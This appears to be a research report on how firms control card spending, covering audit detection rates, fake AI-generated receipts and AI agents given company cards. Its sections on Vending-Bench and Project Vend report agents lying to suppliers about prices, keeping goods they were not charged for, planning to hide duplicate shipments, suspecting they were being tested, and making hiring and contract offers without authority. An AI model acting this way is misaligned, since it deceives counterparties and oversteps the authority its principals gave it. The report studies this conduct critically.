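Ramp has claimed at different times that its AI catches 7 times and 15 times more out-of-policy spending. Neither figure is very informative unless we know what share of violations was caught before. If managers used to catch 1% of violations, catching seven times as many would still leave 93% undetected.

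Rejections by Ramp's AI peak in a customer's first 30 days and then fall. Ramp attributes the fall to employees adjusting their spending, which may be partly true. But customers also revise their policies an average of at least twice in six months, so some purchases may be allowed now that weren't before. Employees could also be learning which explanations get approved.

The estimates of saved time are more believable, although they involve the same conflict of interest. *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) repeats figures that the travel software company Navan took from a 2025 Forrester study of organisations using Navan. Employees saved 24 minutes per expense submission, worth $19.20 at $48 an hour, and finance teams spent 40% less time on auditing and reconciliation. Ramp estimates that a company with 10,000 employees would save $435,000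 in wages, or $43.50 per employee. As with the early card surveys, a firm gains this money only if employees use the saved time productively.

Emburse's survey is the closest thing to evidence on fraud. Travellers who filed expenses manually admitted cheating at more than twice the rate of those who used automated software. But firms that buy software may also have clearer policies, better training or different kinds of employees. Only 4% of travellers who had never cheated said this was because their employer's process made cheating hard to get away with, which is weak support for the idea that software deters people.

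There don't seem to be any independent measurements of how much these platforms reduce losses or improve compliance, partly because firms rarely share their records. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) tested a fraud-detection system on 10,000 invented business payments because its researchers could find no suitable public dataset.

A large firm could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. It could switch on the AI reviewer in randomly chosen departments and have auditors investigate a random sample of purchases in every department, including those the AI approved. The auditors would need to look for the purchased goods as well as read the receipts.

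## How well does continuous auditing find misuse?

Continuous auditing is automated testing of all or most transactions soon after they occur. It can compare purchases with each other as well as with the policy, so it might flag a technician who buys five pumps for a building that has two. The US Defense Department has published some of the most detailed results from card data. Its auditors and card managers confirmed a problem in about one in seven of the suspicious charges they investigated.

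### From fixed rules to event logs

Fixed rules need only the bank's data and a list of patterns, such as the year-end spending and split purchases that GAO searched for in its audits. These rules are easy to explain to a cardholder, but they find only patterns that somebody thought of beforehand.

Weekend and duplicate tests flag purchases by their dates and amounts. GAO describes about $12,000 of potentially fraudulent purchases, including a kitchen range, computers and gift certificates, made mostly between 20 and 26 December 1999. However, a weekend test is little use for a hospital, which operates every day, and two identical $240 charges could be a double billing or the purchase of two pumps.

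Comparison with peers needs a group of employees who do similar work. If most technicians spend about $700 a month and one spends $1,200, a reviewer can ask why, and may learn that this technician looks after the oldest boilers. The comparison also misses any habit the whole group shares.

Digit tests rely on Benford's law, which says that in many sets of numbers the first digit is d with probability

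log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of amounts should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A cardholder who keeps splitting orders to stay under $1,000 will have too many amounts that start with 8 or 9, but so will an office that buys a $95 ink cartridge every week. The test also needs a lot of data. Someone with 34 claims a year should have one or two that start with 9, so three or four prove very little. In Iyengar's simulation of padded expense claims, a first-digit test flagged about five honest employees for every cheat it found.

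Anomaly detection looks for charges with unusual combinations of features, so no one has to define misuse first. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the charges at random by amount, time, seller and so on, and counts how many splits it takes to separate each charge from the rest. A $900 purchase at 3 a.m. from a new seller takes few splits to separate, which marks it as unusual. But unusual purchases are often legitimate, and the method can miss a thief who is careful to make ordinary-looking purchases.

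Link analysis compares employees' addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts with those of sellers, so it needs personnel and supplier records as well as card data. A simpler version uses only card data to find sellers that just one or two cardholders buy from. GAO says this may indicate a conflict of interest, particularly if the amounts are large.

The most demanding method reconstructs each purchase from event logs, the records of who did what in a computer system and when. If the log shows a purchase on 3 March and the required prior approval on 5 March, the approval was late, even if the finished file looks complete. The log can also show that one person used two accounts to request and approve the same item, or that a manager approved 40 purchases in a minute. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) applied this method to a global bank's purchasing records. They found payments without approval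 and breaches of segregation of duties that the bank's internal auditors had missed in the same data.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm has 100,000 card charges a year, of which 100 are bad. Its software flags 90% of the bad charges and 2% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

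Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts are real, or 4.3%. The software is right about nearly every charge, but there are 999 good charges for each bad one, so even a small error rate produces a lot of false alarms. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of charges that are bad, s is the share of bad charges that the software flags, and f is the share of good charges that it flags by mistake.

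If each alert takes 15 minutes to check at $48 an hour, checking all of them costs $25,056, or $278 for each bad purchase found. That is more than the $240 price of the pump, so the firm would lose money on bad purchases of that size even if it recovered every dollar, unless the checks also deterred misuse or stopped a series of thefts.

A second test can reduce false alerts. Suppose the firm asks the seller's system for a list of the items in each flagged purchase, and a test of that list flags 80% of the bad purchases and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 72 real alerts and about 200 false ones, so 26% of alerts are now real, and checking them all costs about $45 per bad purchase found. But the second test misses 18 bad purchases that the first test caught.

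The second test has to use different information from the first. If both flag weekend purchases, the second will repeat most of the first's false alarms.

The firm could also give each alert a risk score and check the highest first. If the top 300 alerts contain 60 of the 90 bad purchases, each of those costs $60 to find. The other 30 are spread among the remaining 1,788 alerts and cost $715 each to find, so the firm might reasonably stop before reaching them. The score should also reflect the amount. A 5% chance that a $5,000 purchase is bad is an expected loss of $250, compared with only $20 for a 50% chance on a $40 purchase.

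The results also depend on what counts as a bad purchase. GAO estimated that 2% of federal micropurchases were improper. If the firm were looking for any improper purchase, and the same share of its purchases were improper, software with the same error rates would produce 3,760 alerts, of which 48% would be real. A high confirmation rate may therefore mean only that the auditors were looking for something common.

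### How many of the Defense Department's flags were real?

In 2002, the Defense Department searched a year of purchase card data, about 12 million charges worth $6.5 billion. Baker (2010) explains in *Forensic Audit and Automated Oversight* how the team of 300 auditors and investigators chose its tests. A group of 35 experts came up with 115 possible signs of fraud, and the team could turn 40 of them into database searches.

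More than half of the charges, 6.5 million, showed at least one of these signs. The team therefore searched for combinations of signs, which reduced the list to 13,393 charges. Auditors researched 8,243 of them and found some level of misuse in 1,250.

Some combinations did much better than that average:

| Combination | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| Entertainment websites, at weekends or on holidays | 97% |
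| Purchases from one seller by a cardholder who is also the approving official | 67% |
| Internet purchases billed through a third party | 57% |
| Round amounts near the limit, from one seller that few cardholders use | 43% |

Baker doesn't give the number of charges behind these rates, so 97% could mean 29 out of 30. These were also the best performers in the data the team had just examined, so some would probably do worse on the next year's charges.

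Other officials reported the number of cardholders involved in the same review. *How to Save the Taxpayers Money When They Use Government Credit Cards* (Steensma and Kelley, 2004) reports that auditors looked closely at 1,357 flagged cardholders and found that 182 had used their cards inappropriately or fraudulently, spending about $5 million. The auditors referred 41 of the 182 for criminal investigation. The flags covered only a small part of these cardholders' charges, 13,052 of the 562,499 available for review, according to Nextgov's *DOD mines data to detect abuse* (2005).

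Later audits allow a rough comparison:

| Review | Examined | Problem confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cards, 2002, by charge | 8,243 | 1,250 | 15% |
| Purchase cards, 2002, by cardholder | 1,357 | 182 | 13% |
| Army purchase cards, 2009 | 112 | 17 | 15% |
| Travel cards, fiscal year 2023 | 21,532 | 3,251 | 15% |

The similarity is probably a coincidence. The 112 Army charges came from a list of 3,451 that officials considered the riskiest, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Army Needs to Identify Government Purchase Card High-Risk Transactions* (2012), so they were not a random sample. The travel card figures, from the inspector general's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025), count completed cases that card managers had opened themselves, so the rate partly reflects their choices as well as what the software selected. Most of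 the confirmed travel cases were unintentional rule-breaking, and only 86 were potential fraud.

None of these rates measures how much misuse the searches missed. Auditors would have had to examine some of the millions of unflagged charges to find that out.

Finding a few cases of misuse can still justify checking many charges. At one Defense Department office, 79 flagged charges by six cardholders led auditors to examine 4,793 charges by 17 people. They uncovered about $1.7 million of fictitious purchases by a director, all from a company that her brother had set up for the purpose. The fraud had lasted 40 months and averaged $42,500 a month. Stopping it a year earlier would have saved about $510,000, enough to pay a $48-an-hour reviewer to spend more than an hour on each of the 8,243 charges.

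### Unread alerts and outdated rules

A system run by the Defense Department's purchase card office had an extreme false alarm problem. It rated 69,014 of 96,508 Army charges (72%) as high-risk. Checking them at 15 minutes each would have taken more than 17,000 hours. The Army hadn't adopted this system or any similar one. It relied on manual reviews, which had caught only one of the 17 violations that the department's inspector general confirmed.

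One of the 17 was a $2,994 order for 267 shirts. It was one of 405 purchases in which one cardholder spent $1,023,519 at the end of the year on more than 57,000 gifts to help recruitment and retention. Each purchase was under the $3,000 limit. On the day of the shirt order, the cardholder made 20 more purchases from the same seller, so even a simple rule for split purchases would have caught the order.

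Rules also go out of date. After an audit in 2015, the travel card office added rules to find withdrawals at casinos. More than 30% of the casino cash machines in that audit belonged to one company, Global Cash Access, later renamed Everi. Nobody updated the rules, and DoD OIG found that the system failed to flag 1,666 Everi transactions worth $237,950 over 15 months. One Air Force cardholder made 23 transactions worth $10,633 at two casinos. The bank declined another nine, but only because they exceeded the card's credit limit.

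The office also never made a rule for purchases from Google, even though card managers had already classed 149 of them, for things like games and music, as misuse or worse. It missed another 6,139 such transactions, worth about $150,000. Meanwhile, overlapping rules gave the highest risk score to more than 215,000 cash withdrawals, although travellers may withdraw cash for expenses and officials didn't consider these the riskiest transactions.

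A good rule doesn't help if nobody sees its alerts. About 3.9 million travel card transactions, worth $1.2 billion, went unreviewed in the system because the responsible managers had no active accounts. One of these managers oversaw 386,559 cardholders and hadn't known the system existed.

The Army's current rules for purchase cards, in *Data Mining Case Review and Closure*, set deadlines to prevent this. The software opens a case whenever a charge breaks a rule. A billing official has to review it within 15 days of the end of the billing cycle, and a programme coordinator has to close it within 30. Coordinators must suspend accounts whose cases are still open after that. The deadlines make cases harder to ignore, but an official can still approve one without reading the receipt.

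### What can random samples measure?

Auditors can't tell how common misuse is by searching for suspicious charges, so GAO and others also draw random samples. In one audit of travel cards described by PYMNTS, a federal inspector general sampled 400 of 48,554 cash advances and 400 of 890,132 purchases to estimate how much spending was unrelated to official travel.

A random sample of unflagged charges can also show roughly how much the rules miss, but it has to be large if misuse is rare. In the invented firm, the software missed ten bad charges among the 97,912 it did not flag. An auditor who checked 1,000 unflagged charges at random would have a 90% chance of finding none of the ten. That result would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged charges were bad. That could still be nearly 300 charges, three times as many as the software caught. To be 95%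 confident that no more than about ten bad charges remained, the auditor would have to check roughly a quarter of the unflagged charges and find nothing wrong.

Even a small random sample could deter a repeat offender. If a firm checks 1% of all charges, it has a 1% chance of checking a single theft, but a 46% chance of checking at least one of 62 unauthorised purchases, the number made by a cardholder in GAO's guide. Nobody should be able to predict which charges the firm will check.

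The Army uses random checks more narrowly. Local offices can adjust some of the Army's rules so that certain cases close automatically, and the software reopens a random 1% of those cases for review. This tests whether the adjustments are safe, but not whether the rules fail to flag purchases that they should.

### How audits change what buyers do

Buyers may behave better when they expect an audit. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) cites studies of road building and public procurement which found that a higher risk of audit reduced corruption. But the paper's own study found that audits in Chile made public bodies buy less competitively.

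In 2011 and 2012, Chile's national auditor scored public bodies by importance. Those just above certain cut-offs were more likely to be audited than similar ones just below. The bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't arrange to stay under a cut-off. Comparing those on either side is therefore almost as good as choosing whom to audit at random.

After an audit, public bodies used fewer open auctions and more direct contracts, in which the buyer picks the supplier. They justified more than half of this shift by citing emergencies. Many of the new direct contracts needed only one quote, whereas the auctions they replaced often had more than three bidders. More contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices also seem to have risen, but price comparisons were possible for only some products.

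The likely reason is that auditors have more to check in an auction. The audit checklist had 53 possible checks that applied mainly to auctions, and four to seven for direct contracts. If a careful buyer has a 1% chance of a mistake on each item, the chance of at least one mistake is 41% with 53 checks and 5% with five. Real audits didn't apply every check, but in 105 contracts that the auditor examined for the researchers, auctions still received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many violations in the auctions.

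Formal punishment was rare, but buyers worried about their careers and reputations. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% thought the overall consequences of a violation were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check the same number of steps in both kinds of purchase, examine more direct contracts, or look harder at the reasons for avoiding an auction. They also suggest reducing the penalties for small mistakes in an auction.

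These were public contracts, but the same incentive could easily arise with card purchases. A cardholder who gets three quotes creates three documents that an auditor can fault, while one who takes the first price creates none. An audit that only counts missing or faulty paperwork could therefore discourage people from comparing prices.

### AI-generated receipts

Employees faked receipts long before AI, but image generators have made it much easier. The best figures come from AppZen, which sells software that detects fakes. It found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By September the share was 14%, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. It had reached 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*.

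The headline goes too far, because the 71% is a share of the fake documents AppZen caught. A lot of expense fraud, such as claiming a dinner with a friend as a business meal, involves no fake document. Some of the rise may also come from better detection of AI images. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that AppZen's co-founder said fakes were still an extremely small share of all receipts.

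The amounts are small too. AppZen's figure is based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The employees claimed $148,143 in total, or about $101 per receipt and $199 per employee. The co-founder believes that employees choose amounts low enough for automatic approval, and $101 would be well below the $1,000 threshold that Ramp describes as common.

A survey suggests that faking expenses with AI is far more common than AppZen's average of about four employees per affected company implies. Atomik Research questioned 2,000 British and American workers for Emburse, an expense software company. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense*, 19% had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate one and 6% to replace a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. AppZen may miss most fakes, or the survey may have reached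 unusual workers or asked leading questions. AppZen and Emburse both profit from concern about fake receipts.

People can't reliably spot AI-generated receipts. TechRadar's *Workers are scamming their employers using AI-generated fake expense receipts* reports that an SAP Concur executive said the company tells customers "do not trust your eyes". Software may do better for now, but an employee who knows what the software checks can generate another receipt in seconds.

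### Records the spender can't write

Evidence is safer when it comes from someone other than the person who spent the money. An employee can invent a restaurant receipt without anyone's help, but needs the restaurant's help to change its sales records, and can't create a payment in the bank's records without paying.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the employee | Items, price and date | The employee can forge all of it |
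| Bank record of a company card charge | Seller, total and date | It doesn't show what the employee bought |
| Itemised record sent directly by the seller | Items and price | The seller may be part of the fraud |
| Inspection by a colleague | The item exists | The colleague may collude, or the item may be an old one |

With a company card, the firm would notice an invented purchase at once because it would have no matching charge. A cardholder could still disguise a real charge with a fake receipt, such as one that lists seals for the office boiler when the purchase was a pump for a garden pond. The seller's own list of items would reveal the pump.

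Reimbursement claims are harder to check because the employee's personal bank holds the payment record. A bank statement supplied by the employee adds only a little assurance, since AI can alter it as easily as a receipt. A bill that the hotel or airline sends straight to the firm is better evidence. Independent records can also protect honest employees, including those who used AI to replace a lost receipt, by confirming that the purchase was real.

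Sellers' records are not always reliable. For example, the director's brother could have confirmed all of her fictitious purchases. Baker lists other signs that a file may be false, such as similar-looking invoices from different sellers, or an unusually complete file full of fresh documents and signatures.

GAO recommends that auditors ask the seller for copies of documents, especially when the cardholder's are missing. If the paperwork lacks serial numbers, GAO recommends getting them from the supplier or manufacturer. It also advises auditors to consult fraud investigators before contacting a seller they suspect, because a phone call could warn the people involved.

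## How do AI agents behave when they spend a firm's money?

Several finance companies began offering cards for AI agents in 2026, so a firm can now give one to software much as it would to a technician. In the most detailed test so far, the best AI models almost never overpaid or exceeded a budget, while weaker ones often paid dishonest sellers. In longer trials, some agents bought things nobody needed or made false statements to suppliers.

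### Company cards for AI agents

Mercury, which provides banking services to start-ups, launched its agent cards in August 2026. A person creates a virtual card and sets its budget and permitted sellers. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards* that the agent can't change those limits. It can buy things within them without anyone approving each purchase. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), Mercury's chief executive said customers had already been giving ordinary virtual cards to agents. A separate card at least keeps the agent's charges separate from employees' charges.

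Corpay lets approved agents create virtual cards within the controls a company already uses for such cards (Bacudo (2026), in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*). Ramp issues restricted virtual cards for outside agents through a partnership with Visa. Stripe lets a firm give each agent its own card and suggests, for example, limiting a travel-booking agent's card to airlines and hotels. The authorisation checks are much the same as those for an employee's card.

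There don't seem to be public figures for how many agents have cards or how much they spend. Surveys suggest that finance chiefs are cautious. In PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), 52% would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or the timing of payments, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets. More of them might let an agent make purchases within a fixed budget, which is less risky. But in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% of finance chiefs required two approvals or a callback to confirm outgoing payments, which is hard to reconcile with a card that works without approval of each purchase.

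Ramp also has data on when its customers use AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions.

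Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are better evidence that employees start this use than that they supervise it, because someone who starts an agent in the morning may not check it until after lunch. The data also cover all uses of AI, such as writing software, so they don't show how often agents buy things or whether anyone is watching when they do.

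### The Agent Money Benchmark

In November 2026, the most detailed test of AI agents as buyers was *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026). It gave 12 AI models the same 80 payment tasks. In a typical task, a client wanted to know the combined market value of several companies. The agent had a small budget for buying share price data and company filings, and had to choose the sellers and submit an answer with an expense report.

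The sellers were simulated, and some were dishonest, but the agents made real payments in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per coin. Automatic checks then compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the expense report, much like a three-way match.

Each model tried each task once, which made 960 runs. The agents failed 175 of them.

| Main challenge | Runs | Passed | Success rate |
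|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 324 | 276 | 85.2% |
| Buying within a budget | 324 | 304 | 93.8% |
| Dishonest sellers | 312 | 205 | 65.7% |

AI agents were much better at staying within a budget than at dealing with dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers.

Most failures were overpayments. In 55 runs the main error was paying twice for the same thing, and in another 55 it was paying more than the listed price. An agent could have avoided both errors by checking its own receipts or the seller's price list. Only 25 runs failed mainly because of a wrong final answer.

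When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases (48%). The rate varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Seven of the 12 models paid a repeat charge at least once, and if every model received nine such requests, those seven paid about 83% of the time.

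Three models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna was the weakest, passing 36 tasks, including two of the 26 with dishonest sellers. An agent that makes no payment errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of nearly 4%, so a firm that gave it 1,000 similar tasks a month could still see 37 with errors. The rate would probably be lower with ordinary sellers, because the benchmark deliberately includes so many dishonest ones.

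In one benchmark task, the agent that failed spent less than the agent that passed. The amounts here are multiplied by 10,000 to make them easier to follow. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each had a budget of $240 and had made 12 purchases at $10 each when a seller asked for another $10 for a filing they had already paid for. Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $100, for a total of $220. Sonnet 5.5 paid the $10, for a total of $130, and failed the task because it had made a duplicate payment.

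A budget would not reveal the difference between these two agents, and a manager who looked only at the totals would prefer Sonnet 5.5. One could defend its choice, since $10 is less than $100, but it paid every repeat charge it met, so it probably wasn't weighing the alternatives. A seller who discovered that it pays repeat charges could keep requesting more payments.

Chen and colleagues also estimate how much of each $100 an agent wastes, from $21.00 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.80 for GPT-6 Luna. Half the weight in the estimate goes to a second set of 76 research questions, and the estimate includes the cost of running the AI as well as the cost of the data. Of Fable 5.2's $21.00, $19.60 comes from research answers that missed some of the available marks, not from cheating by sellers.

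An expense record can reveal little about the quality of the work. For example, two models paid $0.0075 each for identical price data to answer one of the research questions. GLM 5.3 scored 87 out of 100 for its answer, while GPT-6 Luna scored zero.

A careful agent costs little to run by a firm's standards. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $1.43 per payment task, including the data, which is less than the cost of two minutes of a supervisor's time at $48 an hour. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.26, passed 78 tasks and also made no payment or budget errors.

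The benchmark has several limits. The agents were spending cents, and nobody knows whether they would treat a $15,000 order the same way. Each model tried each task only once, so the results don't show whether a model that passed would pass again. The agents bought only data, so they never had to check whether a pump had arrived or fitted the boiler. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the agents to the AI models, so they aren't independent of the business they are testing.

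### AI agents that run shops

The payment tasks end after a few purchases, but other trials have lasted for months. Anthropic ran *Project Vend* (2025) with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business. A version of the AI model Claude managed vending machines in Anthropic's offices, finding suppliers and setting prices. It had no access to a payment system, so a person confirmed every purchase.

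The second phase used Claude models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The shopkeeper agent became better at ordinary trading and rarely had a losing week, but customers could still talk it into bad deals. Anthropic therefore added a second AI agent as chief executive and required the shopkeeper to get its approval for financial decisions. The new agent refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots, as expected when both ran on the same model.

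Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the system. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of larger businesses. One agent, based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April with a starting budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the agent found wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees.

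Andon Labs blamed the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can use at once. Once an order drops out, the agent has no memory of placing it. Human buyers forget orders too, but they may notice the gloves already in the storeroom.

The agent also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The ten orders were more likely the result of poor planning than an attempt to avoid a spending limit, since nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to do so. On a card statement, however, they could look like a split purchase.

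*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that an AI-run shop, whose agent had a corporate credit card, went from $100,000 to $60,000 in five months.

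Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think of their own businesses and run them with real money. By early December, eight of these businesses had made 11 sales between them, and each had lost between $18 and $503. These losses don't measure bad purchasing alone, because new businesses have start-up costs and many fail to find customers.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

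Some agents got good prices by deceiving suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, which the supplier then matched. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied.

In most cases that auditors find, a delegate or a seller gains at the firm's expense. Here the firm gains at the supplier's expense, so auditors who checked for high prices or missing goods would find nothing wrong. A manager might even see the cheap sodas as evidence that the agent was buying well.

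The results also show that paying carefully and buying well are different skills. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, although it had made no payment errors in Chen and colleagues' tasks. It repeatedly questioned whether it was in a test, and it treated a supplier's closure as a set-up. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Because the model correctly suspected a test, its result is a less reliable guide to how it would buy for a real firm.

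### Within the budget but outside the agent's authority

A spending limit controls how much an agent can spend, but not which suppliers it can use or what it can agree to. Suppose a supervisor approves a $240 pump from City Pumps, and the agent finds the same model for $170 from a seller the firm has never used. The charge is below the limit and the seller is in an allowed category, so the payment goes through. But PYMNTS points out that a company's approval to buy from a named supplier doesn't cover a cheaper quote from a different seller.

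The agent's choice might be sensible on price alone. If there is a chance q that the new seller never delivers, and the firm would then lose its money and have to buy from City Pumps after all, the expected cost is

$170 + q × $240

This is less than $240 if q is below about 29%. But the firm may have chosen City Pumps for its warranty or because a larger contract depends on regular orders. It may also want to check a new supplier's ownership and bank details before paying. An agent that sees only the item and the price can't take any of this into account.

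Inspectors general found that human buyers make the same mistake with federal cards. A card that works only at City Pumps would prevent the mistake, but it would also block a better seller that the supervisor would have accepted.

There is little evidence on how often AI agents buy from unapproved sellers. In the Agent Money Benchmark, the main error in ten of the 175 failed runs was using either an expired quote or an unapproved seller, and the published results don't separate the two. That is about 1% of all runs, but the tasks were short and the instructions clear. In a real firm, the list of approved sellers may be out of date or in a document the agent never receives.

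Agents can also exceed their authority by making promises. In Project Vend, an employee asked the shop to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. The AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered to hire someone as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. A card limit couldn't have stopped either offer, because neither involved a card payment when the agent made it.

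### When the authority changes after the agent checks it

An agent can also act on an approval that someone has since withdrawn. Suppose that at 9 a.m. a manager approves ten pumps at $240 each for the north building. The agent reads the approval and starts comparing suppliers. At 11 a.m. the manager cancels the request because the firm is closing the building. At 2 p.m. the agent finds an approved supplier with the pumps in stock and pays $2,400.

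An agent's purchase can match every detail of what a manager approved that morning and still be a mistake, because the facts changed between the approval and the purchase. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. An employee could make the same mistake, but might hear about the change from a colleague, whereas the agent has only the information that people or other software give it.

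The risk is greater if the firm stores the same permission in several places and doesn't update them together.

| What the manager changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Only the approval record | The agent keeps buying and the card keeps paying |
| Only the agent's instructions | The card still pays if the agent doesn't read the new version |
| Only the card's limit | The charge fails, but the agent may look for another way to pay |

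Stripe lets a firm tighten a card's limits at any time, for example when the agent's task changes. But cancelling a request in the purchasing system won't change the card unless the firm has connected the system to the card.

A change may also have to reach more than one agent. Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement and other work, according to Fortune (2026). If the lead agent had already passed on the order for ten pumps, it would have to pass on the cancellation too. The firm has even less control once the order reaches a supplier's agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that an organisation can govern its own agents unilaterally, but not when they deal with other organisations' agents.

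The chance that an agent makes a purchase on outdated authority depends mainly on how long before paying it last checked its permission. In a hypothetical firm, an agent makes 1,000 purchases a month at $240 each, and the permission for any one purchase has a 2% chance of being changed per eight-hour working day. If the agent last checked half a working day before paying, about ten purchases a month, worth $2,400 in total, would go ahead on outdated authority. If it last checked one minute before paying, about one purchase every two years would.

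Nobody seems to have measured how often real agents rely on terms that have expired since they first checked them. The closest evidence comes from the Agent Money Benchmark, which includes expired quotes.

Frequent checking helps only if the agent can tell a real change from a false one. During a vote on a name for Project Vend's AI chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and the AI shopkeeper accepted this. After someone suggested renaming the winner "Big Mihir", the shopkeeper announced that a staff member called Mihir was now chief executive. The people running the trial had to restore the AI chief executive to the job. An agent that spends money should therefore get changes to its authority from a record that its customers and suppliers can't edit, not from whoever sends it a message.

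## Can penalties and liability restrain an AI agent as they restrain an employee?

An employee who buys ten pumps after the manager has cancelled the request may be asked to explain the purchase, made to repay the money or fired. An AI agent faces none of these consequences, which is a serious gap because card programmes rely heavily on penalties. Many of their other checks happen after the money has been spent, and audits have often found those checks missing.

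### When does misuse pay?

The economist Gary Becker treated breaking a rule as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. For somebody who cares only about the average result in dollars, misuse doesn't pay when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, F is the penalty in dollars, including any repayment, and G is the gain.

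Suppose a cardholder is tempted to buy a $500 television for home and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty has to exceed $5,000 to deter the purchase. Having to repay the $500 has an expected cost of only $50, and repayment alone can't deter such a person unless detection is certain.

Losing a job is usually a large enough penalty to deter the purchase. An employee who earns $5,000 a month and needs three months to find similar work loses $15,000, so at a 10% chance of detection the expected cost of buying the television is $1,500. At that penalty, even a 4% chance of detection would be enough. But employers in the ACFE's fraud cases dismissed only about two-thirds of offenders. If the same is true here, a 10% chance of detection means about a 7% chance of dismissal, and the penalty has to exceed about $7,350.

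Firms can get away with light checking partly because the threat of dismissal costs them nothing until they have to carry it out. Becker points out that catching more offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives it. For a firm, doubling the chance of detection might take twice as many hours of review. Dismissing an employee means finding and training a replacement, which may be why Murphy's board preferred to keep him.

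Harsh penalties for small offenses leave people little reason to avoid larger ones. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a firm dismisses people for charging a $20 lunch, an employee who has already charged one has little reason not to charge more.

Becker also cites studies of seven serious crimes in which the chance of punishment usually had more effect than its severity. Misuse at work may be different, but the result suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on threats alone.

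### How card programmes use penalties

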